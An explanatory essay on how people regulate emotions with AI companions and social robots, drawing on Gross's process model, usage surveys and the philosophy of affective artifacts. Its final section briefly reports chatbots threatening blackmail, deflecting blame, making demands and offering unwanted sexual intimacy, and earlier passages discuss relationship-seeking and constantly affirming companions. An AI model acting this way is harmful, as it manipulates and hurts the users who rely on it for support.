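# Regulating emotions with AI companions and companion robots

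## How people regulate emotions, and what companion machines are

Many people now use chatbots to calm down after a quarrel, cheer themselves up, feel less alone or get through a bereavement. Some use companion chatbots, such as Replika or Character.AI, which are designed or used for company and emotional support. Many more use a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT. A smaller group, including older people in care homes, spends time with social robots, which are physical machines designed to interact with people through speech, movement, touch or expression.

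Psychologists treat turning to a companion machine for comfort as a kind of emotion regulation. Some philosophers class these machines as affective artifacts, human-made objects that people use in ways that alter how they feel, along with teddy bears and photo albums. Unlike a teddy bear, a companion machine answers, and most of the disagreement about these machines starts from that difference. People disagree about whether the comfort lasts, how it affects a person's own coping and friendships, and who profits from the habit.

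### Emotions and the points at which people change them

The psychologist James Gross developed the account that has organised most research on emotion regulation. Gross (1998), in *The Emerging Field of Emotion Regulation*, treats an emotion as a fairly short-lived set of tendencies to respond, which arise when a person judges that a situation holds an important challenge or opportunity. These tendencies involve behaviour, felt experience and the body: an angry person is inclined to shout, feels angry and has a racing pulse. Regulation is possible because the person need not act on the inclination to shout. A mood lasts longer and is more diffuse. A low mood, unlike most anger, need not be about anything in particular, and it influences thinking more than it pushes a person towards a specific act.

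Emotion regulation is anything a person does to influence which emotions they have, how strong those emotions are, how long they last or how the person shows them. Besides calming down, it includes prolonging pleasure and working oneself up before a confrontation. People sometimes do it without noticing, as when someone hides disappointment at a bad present. Gross deliberately leaves open whether regulation is good or bad. Dampening distress lets medical staff do their work, but it can also help a person dehumanise an enemy. Similarly, showing that a companion machine such as a chatbot changes a feeling does not show that the change is good for anyone.

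An emotion takes time to form, so a person can intervene at several points. Gross's process model lists five. Suppose Joan's manager rebukes her in front of her colleagues for handing in a report late. That evening she is still angry and ashamed. She could phone a friend, stroke her cat, write in her diary or open a chatbot.

**Choosing a situation.** People approach or avoid places, things and other people partly because of how they expect to feel. Joan does this when she picks one of her four options. The friend might be busy, or might think the manager had a point. The chatbot is available at any hour, and she can expect a polite reply. Gross warns that such choices often bring quick relief but cause problems later. For example, a shy person who stays away from gatherings feels less anxious that night but may end up isolated.

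**Changing the situation.** Joan cannot undo the rebuke, but she can still fix the report and speak to her manager tomorrow. A friend who knows the office could advise her to ask for a private word, and a chatbot could draft the email. The cat cannot help with this, and the diary helps only if Joan uses it to work out a plan.

**Directing attention.** Gross includes distraction, concentration and rumination in this category. Stroking the cat or playing a word game with the chatbot would take Joan's mind off the meeting. Rumination keeps attention on the feeling and its consequences, and research that Gross reviews links it to longer and more severe depressive symptoms. Joan could ruminate in her diary or on the phone to a friend as easily as with a chatbot, but the friend will eventually end the call.

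**Reinterpreting.** The best-studied form of this is reappraisal, which means changing an emotion by changing how one interprets the situation. Joan might decide that her manager was passing on pressure from above, or that he was criticising one report rather than her competence. In the experiments Gross reviews, people who reappraised unpleasant films felt less negative emotion, but their bodily reactions to very disgusting films did not always weaken. Gross also cites an experiment by Stemmler that is closer to Joan's case. An experimenter verbally harassed the participants, and reappraisal reduced their physiological response. A friend or a chatbot can suggest a new interpretation of the meeting, but if Joan turns to the cat or the diary, she has to come up with one herself.

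**Altering the response.** By this point the emotion is already under way. If Joan kept a straight face in the meeting, she was using suppression, which means holding back the outward signs of a feeling. Gross (2002) argues in *Emotion regulation* that a strategy that acts this late should have different consequences from one that acts early, such as reappraisal. His earlier review had found that people who suppress move less but show more activity in the sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for action. At home Joan might pour a glass of wine, sit with the cat on her lap, or follow a breathing exercise from the chatbot.

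Gross calls these working distinctions and acknowledges that they overlap. For example, a person who goes to a bar with friends to forget a fight with a coworker is using several of the processes at once. Emotions can also change the situation. If Joan snaps at her friend on the phone, the friend's tone changes, and Joan has something new to react to. For research on companion machines, this mainly means that talking to a chatbot could involve any of the five processes, so if people feel better after a chat in an experiment, researchers can't tell why from that result alone.

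In *Emotion Regulation*, McRae and Gross describe a later version of the model that places these strategies in a longer sequence. A person notices a need to regulate, selects a strategy, carries it out and monitors whether it is working. Joan does all of this herself when she writes in her diary. If she instead types "I had an awful day" into a chatbot, she has noticed the need, but the chatbot's reply may determine whether the conversation turns to soothing, advice or a joke.

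### Regulating through someone else

Interpersonal emotion regulation is regulating an emotion through another party, either by seeking help with one's own or by helping with someone else's. In 1998 Gross wanted to reserve the term "emotion regulation" for a person's own emotions, arguing that helping others involves different motives, but the wider usage has since prevailed. The psychologists Zaki and Williams gave the field much of its vocabulary in *Interpersonal Emotion Regulation* (2013). *Interpersonal emotion regulation* (Niven and López-Pérez, 2025) sets out their three criteria: somebody must have a goal of changing a feeling, the regulation must happen during a live social interaction, and the other person's presence or actions must be integral to it. Joan meets these criteria if she rings a friend in order to feel better, but not if the friend happens to ring about holiday plans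 and cheers her up, or if she thinks about the friend while washing up.

Zaki and Williams then separate two ways such a call could help. In a response-dependent process, the help depends on what the other party does. The friend says she would have been furious too, and Joan feels understood. If the friend had sighed and changed the subject, Joan would have got nothing from the call, or felt worse. A response-independent process helps however the other party responds. To tell the story, Joan has to put her feeling into words, and in doing so she may discover that the audience bothers her much more than the lateness does. That could help her even if the line was bad and the friend heard only half of what she said.

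Writing in the diary lets Joan find the words without a listener, so it resembles the response-independent part of the phone call but isn't an interpersonal process. The cat keeps her company and reacts to her hand, but has no opinion about the rebuke. The chatbot can help her find the words, and this benefit is no harder to explain than the diary's. The response-dependent benefit is more puzzling, because feeling understood normally presupposes someone who understands.

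The help people ask for can differ from the help that works. Niven and López-Pérez report that people typically prefer others to listen with empathy and offer validation, which means telling someone that their feeling makes sense. Yet strategies aimed at the cause of the emotion, such as helping a person see the situation from another angle, appear to be particularly effective at changing it.

Reappraisal offered by another person can also make someone feel worse. In *Interdependence of Blurred Roles and Social Goals in Social Emotion Regulation*, DiGiovanni, He and Ochsner imagine a worker, Ruth, who tells a more senior colleague about a stressful experience. She wants to feel less stressed, but she also wants him to acknowledge the experience. He offers a more positive interpretation, which she takes as a dismissal. Because he outranks her, she hides her hurt, so she suppresses a new bad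 feeling on top of the old one. Joan does not have to defer to a chatbot in this way, and she can tell it to stop offering positive interpretations. But that may not leave her better off, given the evidence that a different perspective often helps more than agreement.

### Companion apps, general assistants and social robots

Companion apps and general assistants now mostly run on the same technology, the large language model. Developers train this kind of program on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then train it further, often using people's ratings of its replies, so that it gives useful answers in conversation. A companion app adds several features to the model.

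The first addition is a persona. The app places a description of a character, including a name, a history and a manner of speaking, before the user's messages, and the model generates replies that fit the description. Developers can also train the model on sample dialogues to build in the character. The second addition is memory. A language model does not by itself retain anything between conversations, so the app saves old messages or short notes about the user and adds relevant ones to the model's input. With a note saved on Tuesday, for example, the model can generate a question for Joan on Thursday about how things went with her manager. Some apps also send unprompted messages. After a period of silence, a timer or rule in the software triggers the model, and its message appears as a notification on the user's phone, like a text from a friend.

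A general-purpose assistant acts by default as a competent helper, and people use it for recipes, code and homework. But the line between assistants and companions has blurred. Assistants can also store memories, and users can give them names and personalities. The models' behaviour has changed as well. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, which means showing personality, simulated emotion and personal interest in order to build a bond. Scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale, though the exact size of the rise is somewhat uncertain because another language model did the scoring.

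People can also come to treat an assistant as a companion without planning to. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,506 posts from a Reddit forum of more than 27,000 members devoted to relationships with AI. They found that these relationships tended to grow out of practical use rather than a search for a partner. Discussion of ChatGPT was common enough to form one of the forum's six main themes. The researchers could collect only the top-ranked posts, and the forum is for people who already have such relationships, so the study helps explain how an attachment can begin but provides very little evidence of how often this happens.

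Social robots have sensors that register touch, sound, light or the robot's own position. A control program turns those readings into actions, which motors carry out. The designers may have fixed the responses in advance, or the program may adjust them with experience, for example by repeating whatever movement last led someone to stroke the robot. Paro, a Japanese robot shaped like a baby seal, wriggles, blinks and makes seal noises when people handle it or speak to it. It has fur, and people can feel its weight on their lap. It does not converse, so for Joan it would be more like the cat than the friend. Other robots do talk, and a developer can connect a robot to a language model, which gives a companion app something like a body.

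### How many people use AI for emotional support

The best recent figures for adults in the United States come from a February 2026 survey, in which 10% reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, compared with 42% who used them to search for information (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Younger adults were much more likely to use chatbots for emotional support. 20% of those under 30 did so, compared with 13% of those aged 30 to 49 and 2% of those 65 and older (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). In an autumn 2025 survey of teenagers aged 13 to 17, 12% had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot and 16% had used one for casual conversation (Pew Research Center, 2026).

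Much higher numbers circulate, and most of the difference seems to come from what the surveys count. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) puts "AI companion users" at 27% of American adults who use the internet, but that includes people who use a language model for amusement. Only half of the group agreed that they use AI to talk through personal problems or feelings, which is between 13% and 14% of online adults and not far from Pew's figure. In the same group, 26% had talked to AI about problems in their work relationships, as Joan might, and 51% agreed that talking to AI helps them feel better when they are stressed or upset.

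Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 adults in Britain, chosen to match the census, before enrolling them in a trial of repeated chatbot use. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily, so most of that third were occasional users. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In that survey, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice.

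The surveys agree better on which systems people use, which are mostly general-purpose assistants. Of the British adults who had turned to AI for company or support, 68% used general-purpose assistants and 5% used products designed for companionship. In the Elon survey, 83% of companion users had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI, though Elon recruited its sample from users of language models such as ChatGPT and Gemini and so may have missed people who use only a companion app. In Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026), 44% of adults used ChatGPT and 3% used Character.AI for any purpose. Even if all the Character.AI users went there for comfort, they would make up less than a third of the adults who get emotional support from a chatbot. Dedicated companion apps do have large followings. Pataranutaporn and colleagues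 cite more than 30 million registered users for Replika by August 2024, though that count includes people who signed up once and never came back. But someone in Joan's position will most likely turn to the chatbot she already uses at work.

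## What an affective artifact is

People made two of the four things Joan could turn to that evening, the diary and the chatbot. Her friend is not a made thing, and the cat is at most a product of breeding. The idea of an affective artifact depends on this distinction between made things and everything else that changes how people feel. It grew out of the broader idea that emotions depend on a person's surroundings much more than most theories had implied.

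### Situated emotions and affective scaffolds

In 2009 the philosophers Paul Griffiths and Andrea Scarantino set out a "situated" perspective on emotion, in which emotions are social signals that change what other people do. They argued that this is a better way to understand emotions than treating them, as many theories do, as internal states that give a person information about how a situation matters to her. They cited research in which people smiled almost exclusively when they faced someone else. They also held that cultural norms and the physical setting support emotions, both over a lifetime and within a single episode.

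*Scaffoldings of the affective mind* (Colombetti and Krueger, 2015) focuses more on what people do to their surroundings. An affective scaffold is any part of the surroundings, including people and places, that supports or shapes a person's emotions. Colombetti and Krueger's examples include music, comfort food, Prozac, clothes, cinemas and friends. People often use these things without deciding to, as when a driver turns on the radio while starting the car.

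Colombetti and Krueger compare scaffolds along three dimensions borrowed from the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who had described how people rely on maps, calendars and written notation to think. One dimension is trust, which here means confidence that something will affect one's feelings in a certain way. Many people trust particular music to relax them or get them through a workout, whereas a holiday might cheer someone up once but not become something she relies on. Trust is strongest in addiction, where a person regards the resource as indispensable. People also trust each other in this sense, for example when they know which friend to call if they want to laugh.

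Another dimension is individualisation, the extent to which a resource and its user have adapted to each other. A professional musician's body and habits adapt to her instrument over years, and she may explore feelings through it that she could not explore otherwise. The sociologist Jean-Claude Kaufmann interviewed women about their handbags, and one told him that going out without hers felt like an amputation. Friends also individualise their relationship, by building up shared jokes. Trust and individualisation tend to grow together, because people rely more on resources that suit them and adapt those resources further through use. The remaining dimension is whether one person or a group uses the resource. A place of worship can support the feelings of a congregation.

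This account also challenges Gross's process model. Krueger and Osler (2019), in *Engineering Affect*, object that Gross treats the surroundings as fairly passive when he writes about choosing or changing a situation. A song keeps shaping a mood while it plays, and another song, a favourite shirt or a Belgian beer would have shaped it differently. On their view, an explanation that omits the song omits part of how the regulation worked.

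### Piredda's definition

Scaffolds include many different kinds of things. In *What is an affective artifact?*, Piredda (2019) proposed a narrower notion that covers only objects. She tentatively defines affective artifacts as objects with "the capacity to alter the affective condition of an agent", and adds that they "in some cases play an important role in defining that agent's self". The agent is whoever has the feelings, and "affective condition" includes moods as well as emotions.

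Facchin and Zanotti's *Affective artificial agents as sui generis affective artifacts* treats this as the standard account and spells out two conditions in it. Someone must have made the object, since that is what "artifact" means. The person whose feelings change must also manipulate the object, meaning interact with it through the senses and movement.

Piredda (2022), in *The Boundaries of Affectivity (and a Coda on Extended Consciousness)*, later describes affective artifacts slightly differently, as material or immaterial objects that a particular person habitually uses to regulate her affective life. This definition is about how someone regularly uses an object, whereas the original was about the effects an object can have on them. Some of the hard cases below depend on this difference.

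Affective artifacts typically have two features, though neither is necessary. The first is personalisation. Facchin and Zanotti give the example of Inga, who toys with the engagement ring Otto gave her when she wants to think tenderly about their life together. The ring has this effect only on Inga, and an identical replacement would not have the same effect. Over the years she has also fitted the ring into her habits, perhaps by keeping it within reach or never taking it off.

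The other typical feature is a connection to the sense of self. Because the ring carries memories that matter to Inga's account of her own life, losing it could feel like losing a part of herself. That feeling would not imply that the ring really is a part of Inga, which would need a separate argument. Piredda and Candiotto (2019) do make a claim that strong in *The affectively extended self*, arguing that the self relies on affective artifacts and practices to build an identity that extends beyond the body.

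Neither feature is necessary, so an office stress ball that anyone might squeeze can also be an affective artifact. Piredda places such impersonal, rarely used objects at one end of a continuum and ones like Inga's ring at the other.

The definition also includes objects whose makers had no emotional purpose for them. Philosophers of technology distinguish an artifact's proper function, what its designers meant it to do, from what it happens to do in a given setting. Facchin and Zanotti call the latter a system function, though "improvised function" is a plainer name. The proper function of soft toys, souvenirs and photo albums is to affect people's feelings. A cup's proper function is to hold liquid, but it may comfort a man because his late wife drank from it. Improvised functions vary with the setting and can conflict with the designer's purpose. A xenophobic poster that once stirred up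 hatred may, on a museum wall, make visitors feel guilty about their country's past.

### How it differs from related ideas

Joan's diary is an affective artifact if she writes in it to calm down. It is also an affective scaffold, a broader category that includes the friend, the cat and a walk around the block, which are not artifacts. Piredda acknowledges that her narrower term leaves out the support people get from one another, but it makes clearer what sort of thing is under discussion. Colombetti (2020), in *Emoting the Situated Mind*, keeps the word "scaffold" so that she can include natural objects, although most of her examples are human-made.

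The diary may also be a cognitive artifact, an object that people make to help them think, such as a map or a calculator. Joan uses it as one when she looks up the date her report was due. Colombetti and Krueger point out that trusting a map mainly means trusting that it is accurate, while trusting a source of comfort means expecting it to have a certain effect. Accuracy may hardly matter to the comfort. Colombetti imagines someone who treasures a scarf because she mistakenly believes her grandmother knitted it. The scarf still moves her because it reminds her of her grandmother.

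Sherry Turkle and Richard Heersmink have written about evocative objects, which remind a person of people and events from their past. In *Oggetti personali ed emozioni*, Piredda compares them with affective artifacts. The two classes overlap, and a diary from ten years ago might belong to both. But a punchball can help someone discharge anger without reminding them of anything, and a ticket stub that falls out of a coat pocket can remind its owner of a former partner when they had no wish to feel anything.

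The most ambitious neighbouring idea is that an emotion can literally extend beyond the body. It builds on an argument by Andy Clark and David Chalmers about a man with mild Alzheimer's disease who keeps in a notebook the facts that other people keep in memory. Since the notebook does the same job as memory, they argued, what is written there should count among his beliefs. Colombetti and Tom Roberts apply this reasoning to feelings. In their example, which Piredda retells, a girl called Eve resents her parents and records their offences in a secret diary. On this view, the diary is part of her resentment, so if she lost it, she would lose some of the resentment itself and not just something that helped sustain it.

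A person who thinks that emotions happen entirely in the brain can still call the diary an affective artifact, because they can agree that diaries change emotions. Colombetti and Roberts are themselves cautious about one part of the thesis that emotions extend into the world, the claim that the conscious feeling of an emotion does so.

### Three ways of classifying them

Piredda sorts affective artifacts by whether they regulate moods, emotions, affects or feelings. In Facchin and Zanotti's examples, a self-help book read to fend off depression regulates a mood, and a punchball regulates an emotion, anger.

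Marco Viola (2021) classifies affective artifacts by the component of the emotional state they change. A furry sweater worn to feel cosy would be a feeling artifact, because it acts on the experience itself. A self-help book is an evaluative artifact if it leads its reader to see her situation more positively, which is close to what Gross calls reappraisal. A "no pain, no gain" poster in a gym is a motivational artifact, because it pushes people to keep training. The poster also regulates a mood in Piredda's sense, by making people more determined, so both classifications can apply to the same object.

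Colombetti classifies objects by how they affect people. Some, which she calls representational, affect people because they stand for something else, and others through their own physical properties. Her classification covers both natural objects and artifacts.

| Kind | How it affects the user | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational: iconic | It resembles something that matters to her | A picture of a loved one |
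| Representational: indexical | She sees it as the product or trace of a person or event | A sweater her grandmother knitted |
| Representational: symbolic | It refers to something by convention | A wedding ring, as a sign of commitment |
| Non-representational: psychoactive | A substance in it changes her mood or alertness once it is in her body | Coffee, for the caffeine |
| Non-representational: sensory | Its look, sound, smell, taste or texture affects her | Freshly baked bread, for the smell |

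A single object can fall into several of these classes, depending partly on the user. Colombetti's wedding ring is a symbol of commitment, but it also makes her giggle because it reminds her of a joke her husband made about the rings on their wedding day. At other times she likes the feel of something around her finger. She bakes pizza on winter Sundays for the smell and the carbohydrates, and because she has done so since she was a student. An object's physical properties would therefore not be enough to classify it, and one would also have to ask the person what it means to her, if anything.

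### Six test cases

Inga's engagement ring and a child's teddy bear are clear cases of affective artifacts. Somebody made each of them, and handling them changes how their owners feel. Both are usually hard to replace. The teddy bear's proper function is to comfort, though a particular bear may also come to comfort in improvised ways, such as by smelling of home.

A walk in the woods is just as clearly not an affective artifact, even if it calms the walker. Nobody made the woods, and the walker does not manipulate them to calm down. Colombetti and Krueger do count natural surroundings as scaffolds, because people deliberately seek them out for their effect. A landscaped park is a harder case, because gardeners may have designed it to soothe visitors.

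A friend is also a scaffold, but not an artifact. The two may comfort Joan in the same way on a bad evening, but they are classed separately because of where they came from. This difference might not matter for predicting how Joan will feel afterwards. It matters more for understanding what she can expect of the thing that comforts her, or what she owes it.

A sedative is a disputed case. It seems to fit Piredda's wording, since a company made it and people take it to feel calmer. Colombetti lists drugs for anxiety among psychoactive substances, and she and Krueger had already counted Prozac as a scaffold. But a tablet has neither of the typical features, because any other tablet from the packet would do as well and few people would feel that they had lost part of themselves if they dropped one. Taking a sedative also may not count as manipulation, since the person only swallows the tablet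 and the drug then acts chemically. Krueger suggested in 2018 that genuine scaffolding requires influence in both directions, so lighting candles to relax would not qualify, because the person's mood has no effect on the candles. A sedative would fail the same test. Piredda's definition has no such requirement, so it includes the sedative as an untypical example.

The propaganda poster is a harder case. Facchin and Zanotti, following Viola, use it as an example of an object whose proper function is to change people's feelings. But a passer-by who becomes more hostile to foreigners after seeing the poster hasn't used it for anything. The person who put it up used it to change other people's feelings. The poster is therefore an affective artifact if the object only needs the capacity to alter someone's feelings, but not, at least for the passer-by, if the person must use the object to regulate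 his own. It would meet both definitions for a party member who hangs it in his bedroom to keep himself angry.

In *Mind Invasion*, Slaby (2016) gives a reason to hesitate before concluding that the poster is an affective artifact only for the party member. He complains that philosophers of emotion favour examples in which an individual uses a device to improve her own experience, such as a musical instrument or a fancy handbag, and that these examples draw attention away from more troubling cases. A definition that requires the affected person to be the user would build in the same preference.

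### Whether the concept is too broad

If improvised functions are enough, any human-made object might become an affective artifact, as the widower's cup did. A term that applied to every object in the house would be uninformative.

Philosophers have developed this objection most fully for scaffolds. Slaby had warned that the idea would be empty if every object that causes a feeling counted. Saarinen (2020), in *What can the concept of affective scaffolding do for us?*, argues that the main attempts to prevent this fail. Slaby treated trust and individualisation as requirements, but Colombetti and Krueger count an occasional holiday, which nobody relies on regularly. Krueger's requirement of mutual influence excludes the candles, but by the same reasoning it should exclude Prozac and a brightly coloured sweater, both of which he and Colombetti had counted. If shopping malls, airports and offices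 also count, where other people have arranged the surroundings, most feelings begin to seem to have a scaffold of some kind.

Restricting the idea to artifacts excludes friends and lakes, but not household objects. Facchin and Zanotti reply that this objection confuses what might be an affective artifact for someone, which includes every human-made object, with what actually is one. Duct tape and door handles, for example, rarely play a part in how people manage their feelings. Facchin and Zanotti do not pursue the matter further, and say that they are assuming the received view.

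The logic of this reply is sound. The word "weapon" works in the same way, since a candlestick can be a weapon even though most are not. But the reply requires defining affective artifacts by their use, and Piredda originally defined them only by their capacity to alter someone's affective condition. Suppose a door in Joan's flat squeaks every morning and irritates her. It alters her affective condition, and she operates it by hand, so it would be an affective artifact under the original definition. Excluding it requires the further point that Joan does not use the door to regulate how she feels.

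"Use" should not require a conscious plan, since people reach for the radio or a favourite mug without one. One workable test is whether the person would change her behaviour if the effect disappeared. A driver whose usual station stopped cheering him up would probably try another. Joan would be glad if the door stopped irritating her, but she would still open it. Piredda's later word "habitually" seems too strict, because it would exclude a punchball that someone hits once, in a rage, and never again. The definition works better if it requires use but not habit. The poster on the street remains a problem unless the definition also covers objects that people use to influence other people's feelings.

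The amended reply rebuts the objection that everything qualifies, but it is less effective against the milder objection that a great many things still do. People choose curtains, lamps and armchairs partly for how a room will make them feel, and it is not very interesting to learn that an armchair is an affective artifact. Saarinen accepts that the concept of a scaffold also applies widely. He would judge its usefulness case by case, by whether it shows something new about how the surroundings support a feeling, and he thinks it shows almost nothing new about a hot shower.

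The label "affective artifact" also seems to explain little by itself, and most of the explanation comes from the distinctions that accompany it. Inga's ring and a sedative may both calm her before a difficult day. The ring calms her because of what it means to her, so an identical ring would not work, whereas any tablet of the same drug and dose would.

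## Whether companion chatbots and robots are affective artifacts

A companion chatbot differs from both the ring and the tablet. On the first evening, it has no history that would make it precious to Joan, and unlike a tablet, what it does depends on what she tells it. Facchin and Zanotti argue that such systems are still affective artifacts, but of a distinct kind. They call them affective artificial agents, meaning software or robots designed to interact with people in emotionally significant ways. "Agent" here has only its technical sense of a system that takes in information and acts on its surroundings.

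### Why Replika and Pepper qualify

The two cases are the Replika app and Pepper, a robot launched in 2014. Pepper is 1.2 metres tall, moves on wheels and has 17 joints for gesturing. Its press kit presents it as the first "emotional robot". The software estimates a person's mood from voice, face, gestures and words, and the robot responds by changing its voice, posture or eye colour. People have used it in shopping malls, teaching and the care of older people. Replika has no body beyond an on-screen avatar. The user picks the avatar's name, appearance and personality, such as "shy" or "sassy", and sets the relationship to friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. The app also keeps an editable list of facts about the user and a diary in the avatar's voice.

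Companion chatbots and robots easily meet Piredda's definition. Companies made Replika and Pepper, people type or talk to them, and both can change feelings. Their makers intended them to do so, which makes comforting or entertaining people their proper function. Facchin and Zanotti add that the maker's intention isn't essential, because Piredda also accepts improvised functions. So the general-purpose assistant Joan has at work becomes an affective artifact when she uses it to calm down, much as the widower's cup became one.

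Facchin and Zanotti are less convincing about which sort of affective artifact companion chatbots and robots are. They suggest that in Viola's classification these would probably be feeling artifacts, which act on the experience itself, as when Replika helps a lonely person feel loved. But a chatbot could also persuade Joan that her manager was passing on pressure from above, which would change how she evaluates the meeting, or urge her to ask for a private word, which would change what she is motivated to do. A single conversation could change her feelings, her evaluation and her motivation.

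### Whether users feel the system to be part of themselves

Facchin and Zanotti argue that people do not feel that an affective artificial agent is part of them, whereas Inga might feel that way about her ring. They derive this claim from Piredda's account, on which people come to feel that an object is part of them to the extent that they have tailored it to their needs and can always reach it. A chatbot on a phone is always within reach, though most robots are not. Tailoring is the bigger obstacle. Putting a football sticker on Pepper does not change how the robot behaves. Deeper changes would take programming skills that most owners lack, and Replika's users have little or no say in how the company trains the model. Even if they had a say, such models are so hard to understand that users could hardly steer one towards a chosen emotional trait.

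As evidence, Facchin and Zanotti cite *My Chatbot Companion* (Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues, 2021), which reports interviews with 18 people who had developed a friendship with Replika. None of them described the avatar as part of themselves. When asked how they would feel if it disappeared, they typically said only that they would be sad. Facchin and Zanotti found the same pattern in Reddit posts from after Replika's maker restricted erotic roleplay in early 2023. One user compared the change to losing a friend, and another to having a lobotomised partner.

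The interviews are weaker evidence than they seem. Skjuve and colleagues chose people who had befriended Replika, and based the study on a theory of how relationships deepen as people disclose more about themselves. People chosen for this friendship and asked about it will mostly describe Replika as a friend, so the fact that 18 of them did not volunteer another description shows little about whether other users would.

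The premise about tailoring is also outdated, as Facchin and Zanotti warned it might be. It was debatable even for the older Replika, since in *My AI Friend* Brandtzaeg, Skjuve and Følstad describe friendship with the app as more personalised and tailored to the user's needs. A user can now write a page of ordinary English about how a companion should speak, what it should never bring up and when it should disagree, and the model will mostly follow it. These instructions change the companion's behaviour, not just its appearance. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found forum members advising each other on how to rebuild a lost companion with custom instructions. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) reports that some Character.AI users tried to shape a character to match their memory of someone who had died. Stored notes also add a shared history with no effort from the user.

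This control is incomplete. Members of the same forum complained that a companion's personality changed even when the model version had not. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which examines teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, reports that the chatbots did not always keep to the persona a user had requested. But Inga also had no say in how the jeweller made her ring, which became hers through years of wearing it. Facchin and Zanotti therefore set a stricter standard for chatbots than Piredda does for the ring.

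The users most attached to their AI companions still seem to describe them as somebody else. This suggests that tailoring isn't what matters, since if it were, many users in 2026 should feel that their companions are part of them. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from 381 accounts protesting at OpenAI's removal of the GPT-4o model for most users in August 2025. Some users mourned a named individual. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote, and another said that using a new model was like meeting a new person. There were exceptions, such as a user who called the model "my soul" in a farewell. The posts were public appeals, so their writers may have exaggerated, and they reveal little about ordinary users. Still, if companions did extend the self, one would expect to see it in devoted users like these.

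A better explanation is that the system responds to its user. In their summary of the paper, Facchin and Zanotti themselves suggest this, writing that the systems' agency prevents users from perceiving them as extensions of the self. However carefully Joan has tailored the system, it is hard for her to experience it as part of herself when it asks about her day and then disagrees with her.

The cases in *Emotional AI as affective artifacts* (2024) fit this explanation, although Ho and Ho draw the opposite conclusion. They apply Piredda's concept to a much wider range of technology that senses or predicts emotions, including recommendation algorithms, voice assistants, workplace stress trackers and robots, and argue that it does extend the self. Their best examples are recommendation feeds. Someone who wants to become more scientific watches science clips for longer than she otherwise would,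 to train the feed, and can take pride in the result. Others log out before letting anyone else use the app, so that another person's taste will not affect their recommendations. Some of these examples come from people Ho and Ho have met rather than from systematic research. Feeds, however, do not converse with users, who can tailor them without any programming. When Ho and Ho turn to robots, they quote an 84-year-old man in Japan who talks to a robot called Haruto "as if he is a friend".

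Ho and Ho's wider use of the concept also raises the problem of the propaganda poster again. An employer may introduce a stress tracker to manage its staff. The tracker alters the worker's feelings, but it isn't clear that she is the one using it. In one study that Ho and Ho cite, some people found that the readings made their stress worse.

A chatbot that imitated its own user might come closer to a ring or a feed. Early Replika partly did this. A Quartz reporter who tried a test version described a bot that learned to respond as its user would. Researchers have since mostly studied AI in other roles. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on human-computer interaction, counts 24 cases in which AI is an extension that "clones" the user, 88 in which it is a collaborative partner, 69 in which it is a tool outside the self, and 54 in which it is a mirror.

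### How a companion shapes self-image

Friends influence how a person sees herself, even though they are not part of her. For example, someone whom other people call stubborn may come to believe it. Leuenberger's *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* starts from this kind of influence. Companion chatbots now supply some of this feedback, so they can change a person's self-image without feeling like part of her.

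Leuenberger sees some benefits. The conversation is entirely about the user, so it can prompt reflection as a diary does, and it may be easier to admit something embarrassing to a program than to a person. Users can also try out sides of themselves that they would hide from others. In interviews reported by *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), one participant said that putting feelings about identity and ethics into words for a companion had sharpened their views. Another had become more confident, but could not tell whether this came from the AI's constant affirmation or from working through psychological problems. Some people deliberately keep their own identity out of these experiments. One Character.AI user used fake names in roleplay for fear that acquaintances might see the chats.

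The risks come from the same features. A user who is cruel to an agreeable companion meets little anger or resistance, so he may not recognise his behaviour as cruel. The companion also has only the user's account of events. Suppose Joan has handed in three late reports and tells the chatbot about only one. The chatbot may help her see herself as a conscientious worker with an unfair manager, whereas a colleague would know about the other two. Leuenberger bases her argument on the design these products share and acknowledges that the effects will differ between people. She suggests letting users adjust how agreeable a companion is, but this would help Joan only if she wanted to hear about the other reports.

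*Knowing oneself through and with AI* (Osler, 2025) connects this with people's older habit of distributing the stories they tell about themselves onto digital technologies. A photo album or a diary can also hold such a story, but a chatbot replies to it, and Joan may tell it differently the next time.

### Thin agency and the models of 2026

Replika sends the first message, asks questions and gives opinions, whereas teddy bears and rings do nothing until someone picks them up. This is agency in a stronger sense than the sociologist Bruno Latour's, which Facchin and Zanotti set aside. Latour attributed agency to a speed bump because it pushes drivers to slow down. Facchin and Zanotti still call the agency of these systems "thin". Unlike humans, the systems do not experience things as good or bad, cannot choose to break social rules, and can be drastically altered by their makers.

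The claim about experience is the hardest to test. People experience things as attractive or repulsive, and events as welcome or dreadful. Facchin and Zanotti doubt that Pepper or Replika experiences anything, let alone in this way. A 2026 model can express delight much more convincingly than Replika did in 2023, but that does not settle whether it feels anything. Its developers trained it on text by people who had felt delight, so one would expect such expressions either way. The contrast between people and these systems remains plausible but unproven.

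The contrast about social rules has held up less well. Facchin and Zanotti say that most chatbots can only be polite, and that any offence is an error for their makers to correct. But users can now ask for a rude companion, and some chatbots are rude unprompted. Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, mention chatbots that have professed love and threatened blackmail. Some of the protesters Lai studied complained that GPT-5 deflected blame and made demands. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, some users who asked a companion for comfort got unwanted sexual intimacy.

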